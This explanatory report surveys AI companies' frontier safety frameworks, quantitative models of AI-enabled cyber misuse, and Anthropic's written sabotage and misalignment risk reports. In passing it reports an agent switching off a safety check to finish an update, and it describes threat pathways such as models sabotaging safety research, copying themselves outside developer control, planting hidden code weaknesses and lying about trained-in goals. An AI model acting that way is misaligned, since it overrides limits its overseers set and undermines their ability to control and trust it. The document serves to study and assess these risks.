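A developer that starts from a capability might note that its model can find unknown flaws in software, then ask what people could do with that ability. A developer that starts from an outcome might set out to prevent anyone from shutting down a country's payment system for a month, then work out which scenarios could lead to that and whether its model would make any of them possible.

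Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 is the usual example of a framework that starts from outcomes. Meta named catastrophic outcomes in two areas, cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons, and described threat scenarios that could lead to them. It then asked whether a model would uniquely enable any of those scenarios.

Starting from outcomes helps a team judge which test results matter. To write the payment-system scenario, the team has to decide who the attackers are, what access they have and which step they cannot manage alone. A high score on a hacking test then matters only if it is relevant to that step. However, the whole analysis depends on the initial list of outcomes. Neither of Meta's two areas, for instance, was specifically about a model that escapes human control on its own initiative.

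Starting from capabilities can turn up harms that nobody had in mind, but it also pulls attention towards whatever the developer already knows how to test. In practice the approaches mix. OpenAI starts from capabilities, yet it demands a pathway to a severe outcome, and it credits Meta's framework with partly informing its five criteria. (Some researchers go further and derive thresholds from the expected amount of harm, which the next section covers.)

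### How SaferAI scored risk identification

Stelling and colleagues did this work at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Risk identification, one of four dimensions, consisted of classifying known risks, searching for unknown ones through open-ended red-teaming, and modelling how risks turn into harm.

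The median company scored 16% on identification. The assessors also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion. This was 47% for identification. The ceiling for risk governance was higher, at 75%, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries.

The search for unknown risks was especially weak. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies scored near zero on it because they concentrated on predefined categories, such as CBRN and cyber offence, and described no process for detecting new threats.

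These percentages are based on written commitments, which may differ from practice. The assessors scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, also led the earlier work that their benchmark comes from. The company rankings are also dated, because Anthropic, which had the highest overall score at 34%, rewrote its policy in February 2026.

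The near-zero result for unknown risks seems more reliable than the rankings, because a reader can check fairly easily whether a framework describes a process for finding them. It also matters more for identification, because a company with no procedure for adding risks to its list will probably add them only after an accident or when a regulator insists.

The assessors also found commitments that had weakened between versions without a clear justification, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a sensible correction from a retreat. OpenAI's 2025 revision came with a change log, but the commentator Zvi warned readers in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* not to rely on the log because it was incomplete.

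### Persuasion and other orphan risks

Persuasion was one of four risk categories in OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, and had its own scale from low to critical. The company removed the category in April 2025, although Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent models had already reached "medium". In May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework restored much of what the category had covered, under the name "harmful manipulation".

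Maynard tells this history in Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a preprint that compares documents by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from 2023 to 2026. He argues that regulators had begun to influence the list, and sees little evidence that manipulation suddenly became more probable in the intervening year. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it the "safety differential". He uses "orphan risks" for those that matter to society but that companies have not organised their safety work to address.

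The five criteria largely explain why persuasion is no longer on the list, since failing on severity alone is enough to exclude a risk. Suppose a government uses a model to run thousands of convincing fake citizens before a foreign election. The pathway is plausible, and the scale and low cost may be new. But the operation need not kill anyone or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the country can in principle hold another election.

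OpenAI says it deals with persuasion elsewhere. When it announced the 2025 revision, it pointed to its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. It later added that monitoring after release suits influence operations better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because a persuasion score from a laboratory is little help in identifying who is running fake accounts. Fortune (2025) also noted that persuasiveness is not necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking to chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

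A developer can list manipulation as a risk and still decide that monitoring is the best response, so preferring monitoring does not justify leaving manipulation out of a framework. Maynard accepts that OpenAI's work on persuasion is real but objects that it is discretionary, with no published thresholds, advance commitments or public record of successive versions.

Adding the risk back has not fully resolved that objection. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and gives no capability tiers for this risk in its public document, although the EU Code requires them. The version it gives to the AI Office may include more.

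Maynard identifies four filters that decide which risks survive in company frameworks: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. OpenAI states the measurability and severity filters openly in its criteria. Auditability and competitive cost are harder to establish from documents that companies write for publication, because a company would hardly announce that it dropped a risk to keep up with a rival. (Maynard rewrote the paper himself after an earlier version produced with Anthropic's Fable 5, a model from one of the companies he compares.)

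Google DeepMind is an exception. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, which suggests that a company can fit the risk into a system of capability thresholds if it wants to. Regulators were not always ahead of the companies either. In April 2025, Fortune reported that testing for disinformation had also gone from mandatory to voluntary in Europe, three months before the final Code made it compulsory to cover harmful manipulation.

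### Harms to rights and society

The EU's fixed list does include manipulation. It leaves out discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to mental health, which rarely appear in company lists either. A model that slightly but unfairly lowered the credit scores of 50 million people would affect fundamental rights across a continent. But it would cause no deaths, and lenders could correct the error once somebody noticed, so it would not meet OpenAI's test and would fall far short of Anthropic's idea of a catastrophe.

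Both companies say their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. Anthropic refers other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get proportionate attention. These are reasonable arguments for a short list of risks that can halt a release. If every harm were grounds for halting one, staff would probably learn to work around the framework, and it would stop no releases.

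The World Internet Conference report suggests a way to keep a wider list without that problem. It finds that risks involving misuse and crime, information integrity and critical systems have already caused considerable harm, while the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks remain poorly understood. It recommends quick containment for frequent, fast-spreading harms, sustained monitoring for slow ones, and tests and thresholds before release for potentially irreversible ones. A developer could do the same and keep its strictest rules for the few risks that need them.

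Legal incentives may discourage developers from including more risks in their frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The statute requires developers to address catastrophic risk, so they cannot avoid liability by leaving it out. But a cautious lawyer might well advise them to promise nothing about social harms that the statute does not cover.

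### The dispute over cyberattacks

None of Anthropic's four thresholds covers people using a model for cyberattacks. Its August 2026 risk report likewise concentrated on misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi finds it odd "even now" to leave cyberattacks out of the core threat models. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with them in practice.

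OpenAI treats cyber as one of its three main risks. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Part of the disagreement is about how severe a harm must be for a framework to include it. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a worldwide attack on industrial or financial systems might plausibly cause. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe are graver, so its omission of such attacks is at least consistent with its definition.

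Another question is whether to judge cyber capability in isolation. OpenAI tracks it partly because a model could disable the controls on other risks. Anthropic covers some of this danger under misalignment, where its eight pathways to catastrophe include a model that copies itself to outside computers and one that plants hidden weaknesses in code. The core threat models do not cover a criminal group that uses a model's cyber skills for its own ends.

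Anthropic signed the EU Code, so it still has to assess cyber offence for the AI Office. Critics think cyber deserves the same regular public argument as the other threats. They have the better case, because the main reason for leaving cyber out assumes that cyberattacks are a standalone threat, and much of their danger comes from the other harms they make possible.

### Accidents and the model's surroundings

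Most entries in the table describe what a model can do, so Ziosi and colleagues' criticism that frameworks neglect affordances applies to them. Anthropic's misalignment threshold is an exception because it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have both extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company, where it might influence the training of its successors, but not in an app for writing poems.

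Zvi points out that Anthropic's threat model is also narrow in that it covers only intentional harm, leaving out sloppy code and honest mistakes. He argues that most of what went wrong at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack was incidental harm, done by models pursuing something else. For the same reason, it would be hard to fit the water company's agent, which switched off a safety check to finish its update, into the threat model.

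Anthropic's policy concentrates on sabotage with irreversible effects, which the company expects would generally have to go unnoticed. This may partly justify giving less attention to honest mistakes, since people are more likely to notice them than deliberate deception. But people may notice a mistake too late, particularly if many agents make it at once.

Zvi raises a similar worry about the revised threshold for novel biological weapons, which now focuses on whether a model can substitute for scarce experts. He considers that a reasonable primary scenario but warns against considering only that one. For example, a model might help a team avoid needing the experts at all.

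In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It promised to revise the framework to better reflect future capabilities "and the environments in which they operate", which amounts to giving affordances more weight.

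OpenAI's published list has changed more slowly than its practice. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at each stage of development that consider a model's access as well as its capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, and the April 2025 version still seems to be in force.

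## Estimating misuse risk from threat actors and expert judgement

Developers disagree about which misuse risks are grave enough to track, and words such as "severe" and "significant" do little to resolve this. Some researchers therefore try to express misuse risk as a number, such as the expected damage per year. They first build a threat model by describing the people who might do harm, choosing a target and the harm it would suffer, breaking the attack into stages, and asking at which stages an AI model would help. They then estimate the numbers, so far mostly from judgement rather than measurement.

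### Who the attackers are

A model that completes a hacking task once in 100 attempts is useful to an attacker with the time and money for 100 attempts, but much less so to one who can make only five. Testers therefore need to know which attackers they are worried about before they can decide how many attempts to give a model or interpret its score. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers describe each threat actor by six attributes before testing begins: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon.

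A profile of a gang that threatens to cut off a city's water might specify five people, including a former utility employee, with rented servers, $50,000 and three months. If the gang had a year, testers should allow the model more attempts. If nobody in the gang had worked for a utility, the model's knowledge of the equipment would matter more.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, has a coarser scale with five levels of operation. It runs from amateur attempts, through professional opportunists and criminal syndicates, to the top priorities of the most capable state institutions. At the second level, for example, RAND imagines one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

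Published safety frameworks are seldom this specific. Zhang collected every description of an attacker from the twelve that were public in April 2026. Magic, which builds AI for programming, describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft's cyber thresholds refer to a "low-skilled actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either weapons or cyber. DeepSeek and MiniMax have published almost no such descriptions, although they release open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them.

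Magic's description is useful because a tester could recruit someone who fits it. But a team might test only for the undergraduate and overlook a patient, retired engineer with less money. Several precise profiles would be better than one.

### Six steps and one product

SaferAI, whose staff scored the safety frameworks, has also published a method for turning such profiles into estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

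1. Choose scenarios, each combining an actor, a target and a type of attack.
2. Describe each scenario through four factors and the stages of the attack.
3. Estimate the baseline risk, with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each factor would change at each level of capability.
6. Combine the estimates, including their uncertainty, into a range for the total risk.

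In the first step, Murray and colleagues discard many of the 560 combinations that their categories for cyberattacks allow. They remove implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favour attacks that have been common in the past. They acknowledge that this biases the selection against new kinds of attack, but think the bias is tolerable over 12 months. That seems reasonable for ordinary crime, but less so for an inventory of systemic risks, where the unprecedented scenarios are often the ones that matter.

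In the second step, the four factors multiply together:

**expected damage per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success**

In an invented example, 20 gangs try to extort water companies. Each gang makes five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $10 million of damage. That gives 100 attempts a year, an average of two successes and expected damage of $20 million. Now suppose that, with AI help, there are 30 gangs, each makes eight attempts a year and 3% succeed, while the damage per success stays the same. That gives 240 attempts, an average of 7.2 successes and expected damage of $72 million, 3.6 times as much.

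| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Annual damage if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 20 | 30 | $30 million |
| Attempts per gang | 5 | 8 | $32 million |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | $30 million |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |

The number of attempts per gang matters slightly more here than the other two factors. Because the factors are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the total, so the factor that grows by the largest ratio has the largest effect. Increasing attempts per gang alone adds $12 million, while increasing only the number of gangs or only the success rate adds $10 million in each case. These separate increases sum to $32 million, but the full increase is $52 million. The other $20 million comes from the factors growing together, as more gangs each make more attempts and a larger share of those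 attempts succeeds.

A laboratory uplift trial, which compares people working with and without a model, mostly measures the chance of success. In this example, it would show a rise of one half but miss most of the added damage. It would not show how many new gangs might join in.

Uncertainty can change the ranking. Suppose experts agree that the chance of success with AI is between 2% and 4%, but their estimates of the number of gangs run from 15 to 150. With the other factors held at their AI-assisted values, the range for the chance of success puts annual damage between $48 million and $96 million, while the range for the number of gangs puts it between $36 million and $360 million. Another hacking test would do little to narrow the second damage range, but good police intelligence might narrow it a lot.

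An average damage of $10 million can also hide very different risks. If 99 out of 100 successful attacks cost $5 million each and the other costs $505 million, the average is still $10 million, but about half of the expected damage comes from one attack. Experts who picture a typical case will probably answer "$5 million". Murray and colleagues say their method is likely to underestimate total risk where damage has such a long tail, and recommend modelling the extremes separately. This is a serious gap for systemic risk assessment, because its purpose is to assess those extremes.

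To keep the formula simple, Murray and colleagues also treat the number of gangs and their chance of success as unrelated, although better odds would presumably attract more gangs.

### Finding the stage where the model helps

The chance of success is usually the most complicated factor, so analysts break it down by stage. Suppose the gang must get into the company's network, reach the control system, avoid detection and then disrupt the supply. If the chances are 50%, 40%, 50% and 20%, each assuming the earlier stages succeeded, the chance of completing all four is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 2%. A model that raises the chance of success at the last stage from 20% to 30% raises the total to 3%.

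A model's skill at an easy stage may therefore matter little. Help with a stage that already succeeds half the time can at most double the attacker's overall chance of success, while help with the last stage could multiply it by five. SaferAI's researchers do not ask experts about stages that attackers already pass at least 85% of the time, because perfect help there would raise the overall chance by less than a fifth.

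Some stages have alternative routes. If an attacker can try two independent routes, with chances of success of 30% and 20%, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. If the attacker can try only one, because a failed attempt would expose them, analysts must estimate which route the attacker would choose.

Dividing an attack into smaller steps makes each estimate easier to give and to challenge. But an expert who judges a whole stage may be half-consciously considering routes that nobody has written down, and these are left out of the estimate when the analyst lists the routes explicitly. Different experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each step, and then the combined estimate describes an attack that none of them had in mind.

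Instead of estimating probabilities, analysts can measure the resources an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues, whose work the methodology paper discusses, look for stages that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources and ask how much AI reduces what those stages require. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because they are easier to combine and cover more kinds of risk, but consider the two approaches complementary. Resource requirements may well be the better guide to how many people will attempt an attack.

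### What nine experts and a language model estimated

SaferAI and its collaborators applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios range from fraudulent messages sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For simplicity, the researchers measured all harm in dollars.

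They took the baseline from threat-intelligence data, case studies and reports by police and security companies, and an expert reviewed each scenario. To test whether reviewers would notice errors, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and one scenario. The underlying data are also poor, since attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often conceal attacks.

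To represent levels of AI capability, the researchers selected five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and five from BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. They then asked how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI model would be to succeed at this stage if a given task were the hardest the model could reliably solve.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part in a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss the differences and then estimate again. They considered only one scenario, in which a criminal group extorts small companies by locking and stealing their data. For every factor and task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those values. Each expert gave 50 such sets of answers in each round.

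The researchers gave the same task to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used only the model for the other eight scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

The researchers combined the answers using Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, a computer picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range and calculated the total damage. It repeated this many times. The researchers drew all the values in a run from one expert because mixing pessimists' estimates with optimists' would have made extreme totals look too rare.

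The AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The biggest relative increase was for fraudulent messages sent by amateurs. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was not the largest contributor in any of them. The models did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

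The estimated damage fell in the other two scenarios, extortion of large companies and espionage by top state agencies. The explanation in the language model's output was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the falls to the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This cut off the costly extremes and lowered the average. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI reduces risk.

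The "seven out of nine" result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario. In that scenario, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. When the factors were multiplied, the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's, and nobody knows which was more accurate.

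The human experts also disagreed with one another, far more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an AI-assisted value three times lower. Another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider uncertainty ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. They calculated a correlation for each expert across the many questions that expert answered, where 1 would mean that the ranges were always widest when the estimates were furthest from the average. The correlations were between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts were almost as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it. The group's average can still be wrong, so the result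 shows only how experts reacted to disagreement.

Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's abilities, with no effective safeguards, and that defenders do not respond with AI of their own. The estimates are also out of date. The study took 55% on Cybench as the state of the art, but by July 2026 the best score was about 93%, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly the level the study treated as a hypothetical future for that benchmark. The study is most useful for showing where disagreement lies. It suggests that developers should spend less effort on refining success rates and more on finding out how many people would attack, how often, and at what cost to their victims.

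### Updating the estimate with Bayesian networks

SaferAI's calculations already use a simple Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows show which ones influence others. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want developers to go further by updating such networks as new evidence arrives.

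Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its model can write fraudulent messages as well as an expert. If it can, 4% of attacks will succeed, and if it can't, 2% will, so the overall chance of success is 2.6%. The model then passes a test that an expert-level system would pass 80% of the time and a weaker one 20%. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is at expert level becomes (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63%, and the chance of a successful attack rises to 3.3%. With a simple capability threshold, the developer would have learned only that the model had passed.

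A network can also represent shared causes. In a two-stage attack, for example, skilled attackers might pass each stage 80% of the time and unskilled ones 20%. If half of all attackers are skilled, the average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But the true figure is 34%, because the same skilled people tend to pass both stages. The researchers in SaferAI's cyber study reduce this problem by asking for the chance at each stage given success at the previous one. Their network works well for calculating the total, but they accept that it can't be used to calculate everything a fuller network could, such as how likely one stage is given success at another.

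Jackson and colleagues propose combining expert opinion with data by treating an opinion as a number of past cases. If an expert puts the chance of success at 30% and the analyst gives this the weight of ten cases, it counts as three successes in ten. After 20 real cases with ten successes, the estimate becomes 13 out of 30, or 43%. The original opinion matters less as the number of real cases grows.

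They suggest weighting experts by their confidence, which looks risky given what SaferAI found. An expert who remained confident while disagreeing with everyone else would get extra weight for it. If an expert has made earlier predictions, analysts would do better to base the weight on how accurate those were.

The white paper is a proposal with a case study on fraudulent messages, and its authors expect early networks to answer fairly narrow questions. A larger network needs many more estimates, which developers would have to get from the same small pool of experts. The advantage is that outsiders could check how a new test result or incident changes the estimate.

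### Deriving a common threshold from expected harm

Companies' current thresholds are hard to compare because they measure different things. Magic sets one threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI's first framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations. OpenAI later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. Google DeepMind refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

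Anterola and colleagues try to express such thresholds in one unit, the expected harm that AI adds in a year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtract the same product calculated without AI. They add up the results and multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. This factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights.

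They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them.

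The 1.5% figure rests on weak assumptions, although it looks like a target an auditor could use. Anterola and colleagues chose their own illustrative values for the attack volumes, success rates and release factors. They also compare a whole year's losses, mostly from small frauds, with the $1 billion figure in California's law, which applies to a single incident. They acknowledge both problems. They count no benefit from defence, although AI-assisted defence probably works best against low-skilled attacks, which account for about 73% of the added harm. Even if defenders prevented all the added harm from those attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

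Their proposed minimum threshold does not depend on the dollar figures. Testers would give a model a simulated corporate network, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Enhanced safeguards would become mandatory once the model's completion rate was distinguishable from zero. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten.

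A single lucky run can trigger the rule, although the rule was meant to prevent this. It requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, which is the case whenever there has been at least one success. Triggering the rule after one success may be a sensible precaution, but anyone who wants stronger proof would have to require a minimum rate, such as 5%, and justify it.

The threshold would have treated the two companies alike in April 2026, when only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. But the strongest models had already crossed it by the time the proposal appeared in July, so it came too late to give early warning. Anterola and colleagues therefore suggest higher levels for models that find software flaws on their own and for those that break into well-defended targets from start to finish.

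They give no number for biological weapons because they consider the evidence too thin. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model supplies information, but some stages of an attack depend on materials or practical skill. If the chance of success at a physical stage is very low, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is also low, however good the information is. If attackers have several routes past that stage, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single route, so an analyst who considers only one would underestimate the risk.

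### The dispute over the baseline

All these calculations depend on the baseline risk the analyst subtracts. Jackson and colleagues argue that comparing each new model with AI systems already available can gradually normalise intolerable risks. This is the "boiling frog" problem again, but here competitors' models can also raise the baseline.

Suppose three companies release equally capable models in the same month. Any one of these models would raise the damage the gangs are expected to cause from $20 million to $72 million a year. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model would change nothing, because the gangs would switch to one of the others. All three then report a marginal risk of zero, and nobody accounts for the extra $52 million.

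One response is to hold the baseline constant. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold assumes a world without generative AI, and SaferAI uses a baseline with negligible AI use. With any of these baselines, each of the three companies would have to report the full increase.

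But a fixed baseline becomes harder to measure every year. Testers will struggle to find people who have never used AI, or a search engine without it. Defenders' habits also change, so success rates from 2021 become a less and less reliable guide to what an attacker without AI could achieve today. SaferAI's baseline will have the same problem, since most of its data date from before attackers widely adopted AI.

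The moving baseline also has a legitimate purpose, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding this one may deprive legitimate users of substantial benefits and prevent little harm. For that argument to work, the developer must show that criminals can actually use the alternative, since a competitor's model behind strong safeguards is not equivalent to an open-weight model.

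A developer could report how a model changes risk compared with both a world without AI and the available alternatives. The first comparison is better for deciding whether a risk belongs in the inventory, since a scenario remains dangerous even if several companies' models make it possible. The second can then inform the decision about release. A developer that reports only the second should at least add up the changes in risk since a fixed date.

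### Predictions that could turn out wrong

A numerical estimate has an advantage over a claim of "significant uplift" because events can contradict it. If analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and consistent records show no change, something in their model is wrong. Murray and colleagues plan to register predictions before the results of uplift trials come in. They have also predicted that once AI systems master BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out substantially more attacks that combine data theft with extortion, enough for security companies to notice the increase.

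This kind of check can work for frequent crimes. If the gangs still averaged two successful attacks a year, chance alone would produce seven or more in fewer than one year in 200. A single year with seven would be strong evidence that the rate had changed, but not of the cause. Attackers, defenders and AI systems all change at the same time, and a rise might also reflect better reporting or cheaper stolen passwords.

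The check hardly works for catastrophes. Suppose AI raises the rate of a catastrophic attack by the same factor of 3.6, from one in 100 years to 3.6 in 100 years. The chance of ten years without an attack falls only from about 90% to 70%. Ten years without an attack would be likely at either rate, so it would be weak evidence about which estimate was right.

Scenario writers can partly get round this by predicting earlier steps. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines the disaster has already happened and writes an account of how it came about. For the water companies, the account might begin with gangs advertising for people who know the control systems, continue with a series of failed break-ins at small utilities, and end with a dozen cities losing their supply on one night. The team can assign dates and probabilities to the first two events and find out within months whether it was right.

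Pre-mortems are also known to mislead, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If an account has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only a 17% chance of happening. A pre-mortem is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely a disaster is. It is more useful for finding stages that the threat model left out and for giving the developer specific warning signs to look for. If the gangs never advertise and the small utilities report nothing unusual, the team should lower its estimate or ask whether the utilities would have noticed.

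## Written risk assessments of misaligned model behaviour

An attacker profile describes people who already intend harm, so an analyst can start with their skills, money and deadline. With misalignment, nobody knows whether the model has a harmful aim. Its resources are the tools, accounts and permissions an organisation has given it, rather than savings or accomplices. That access may be extensive at an AI company that uses the model to write the company's own software.

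Risk assessments of misaligned behaviour cannot rely on counting attackers, because copies of a model come from the same training and probably share the same tendencies. Police who catch one of 20 gangs learn little about the other 19, but a developer that catches one of 10,000 copies misbehaving learns something about all of them. If the developer misses the tendency, all 10,000 may have it.

Developers ask whether a model has a harmful tendency, whether it could act on that tendency, and whether people would notice in time to prevent the harm. They have no equivalent of crime statistics to help answer these questions. Since October 2025, Anthropic has tried to answer them in a series of long written arguments, in which it sets out its evidence and rates the risk in words. The ratings have risen gradually as the models have improved.

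### The first sabotage reports

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might later impose. Anthropic (2025) completed the main draft on 20 August, so the evidence mostly dates from that summer and concerns Claude Opus 4. The report assessed the risk that a model, acting on its own, would make a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman and colleagues were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They rated the risk very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published an internal and an outside review with the report.

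The harm in this threat model is indirect. If a model altered the results of a safety experiment, the company might later trust a more capable successor that it should have kept under tighter control.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with the argument laid out more formally in four claims:

1. Anthropic's training practices are relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
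2. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, which included simulated scenarios, inspection of the model's internal workings and monitoring of early use, found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from that assessment.
4. Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without showing its reasoning in text, or to carry out complex long-term plans, so it would struggle to do anything ambitious under monitoring.

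"Coherent" here means that the model would pursue the same goal across many situations and take opportunities to hide it. Anthropic also considered context-dependent misalignment, in which a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations and does nothing to further or hide it elsewhere. The company admitted that its case against this kind was weaker, because testers might never try a situation that triggers it.

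The second claim depends heavily on the third. A clean test result is weak evidence of alignment if the model could have passed while misaligned, so Anthropic has to argue separately that Opus 4.6 could not have done so.

Anthropic based the first claim partly on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5. People had used it so widely that the company would have expected to see warning signs if it had been pursuing a hidden goal. Anthropic's researchers had also deliberately trained misaligned models and found it surprisingly hard to make them consistent. Some readily admitted to lying when pressed, and one needed intensive extra training to stop it from confessing its objective. This is decent evidence that a small accident in training will not produce a model that consistently carries out sabotage and hides it, but most of the experiments used weaker models than Opus 4.6.

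Anthropic also checked whether its training tasks might reward a model for seeking power. It gave Opus 4.5 the training code and asked it to score each task environment from 0 to 100. No environment scored above 18, apart from a few where the scoring failed to run. A weakness of this check is that one Claude model assessed the training of the next, so problems that Opus 4.5 missed could also be missing from the evidence about Opus 4.6.

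Anthropic then went through eight pathways to catastrophe, which fall into four pairs. A model could undermine safety research, prepare the way for future misaligned models, operate outside its developer's control, or interfere with rival AI companies and governments. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".

### Extending the argument to the whole company

The same month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered everything the company was doing, including models that only its own staff could use. It repeated the sabotage argument and rating, and added chapters on automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low", the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel weapons low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

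Anthropic prioritised forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to at least 3%. By this reckoning, such sabotage would do about half as much expected harm as the catastrophes it made more likely, which is why Anthropic ranks it close to its gravest concerns.

For each risk, Anthropic committed to discussing both the marginal risk its systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If companies reported only marginal risk, three that posed the same danger could each report zero because the other two already posed it. The industry-wide figure partly solves this problem because it includes the danger they share.

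### Mythos Preview and the higher rating

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covered Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released so far, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A weaker harmful tendency can still produce a larger risk in a more capable model, and Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, particularly at software engineering and hacking. Anthropic's staff also let it work with less supervision.

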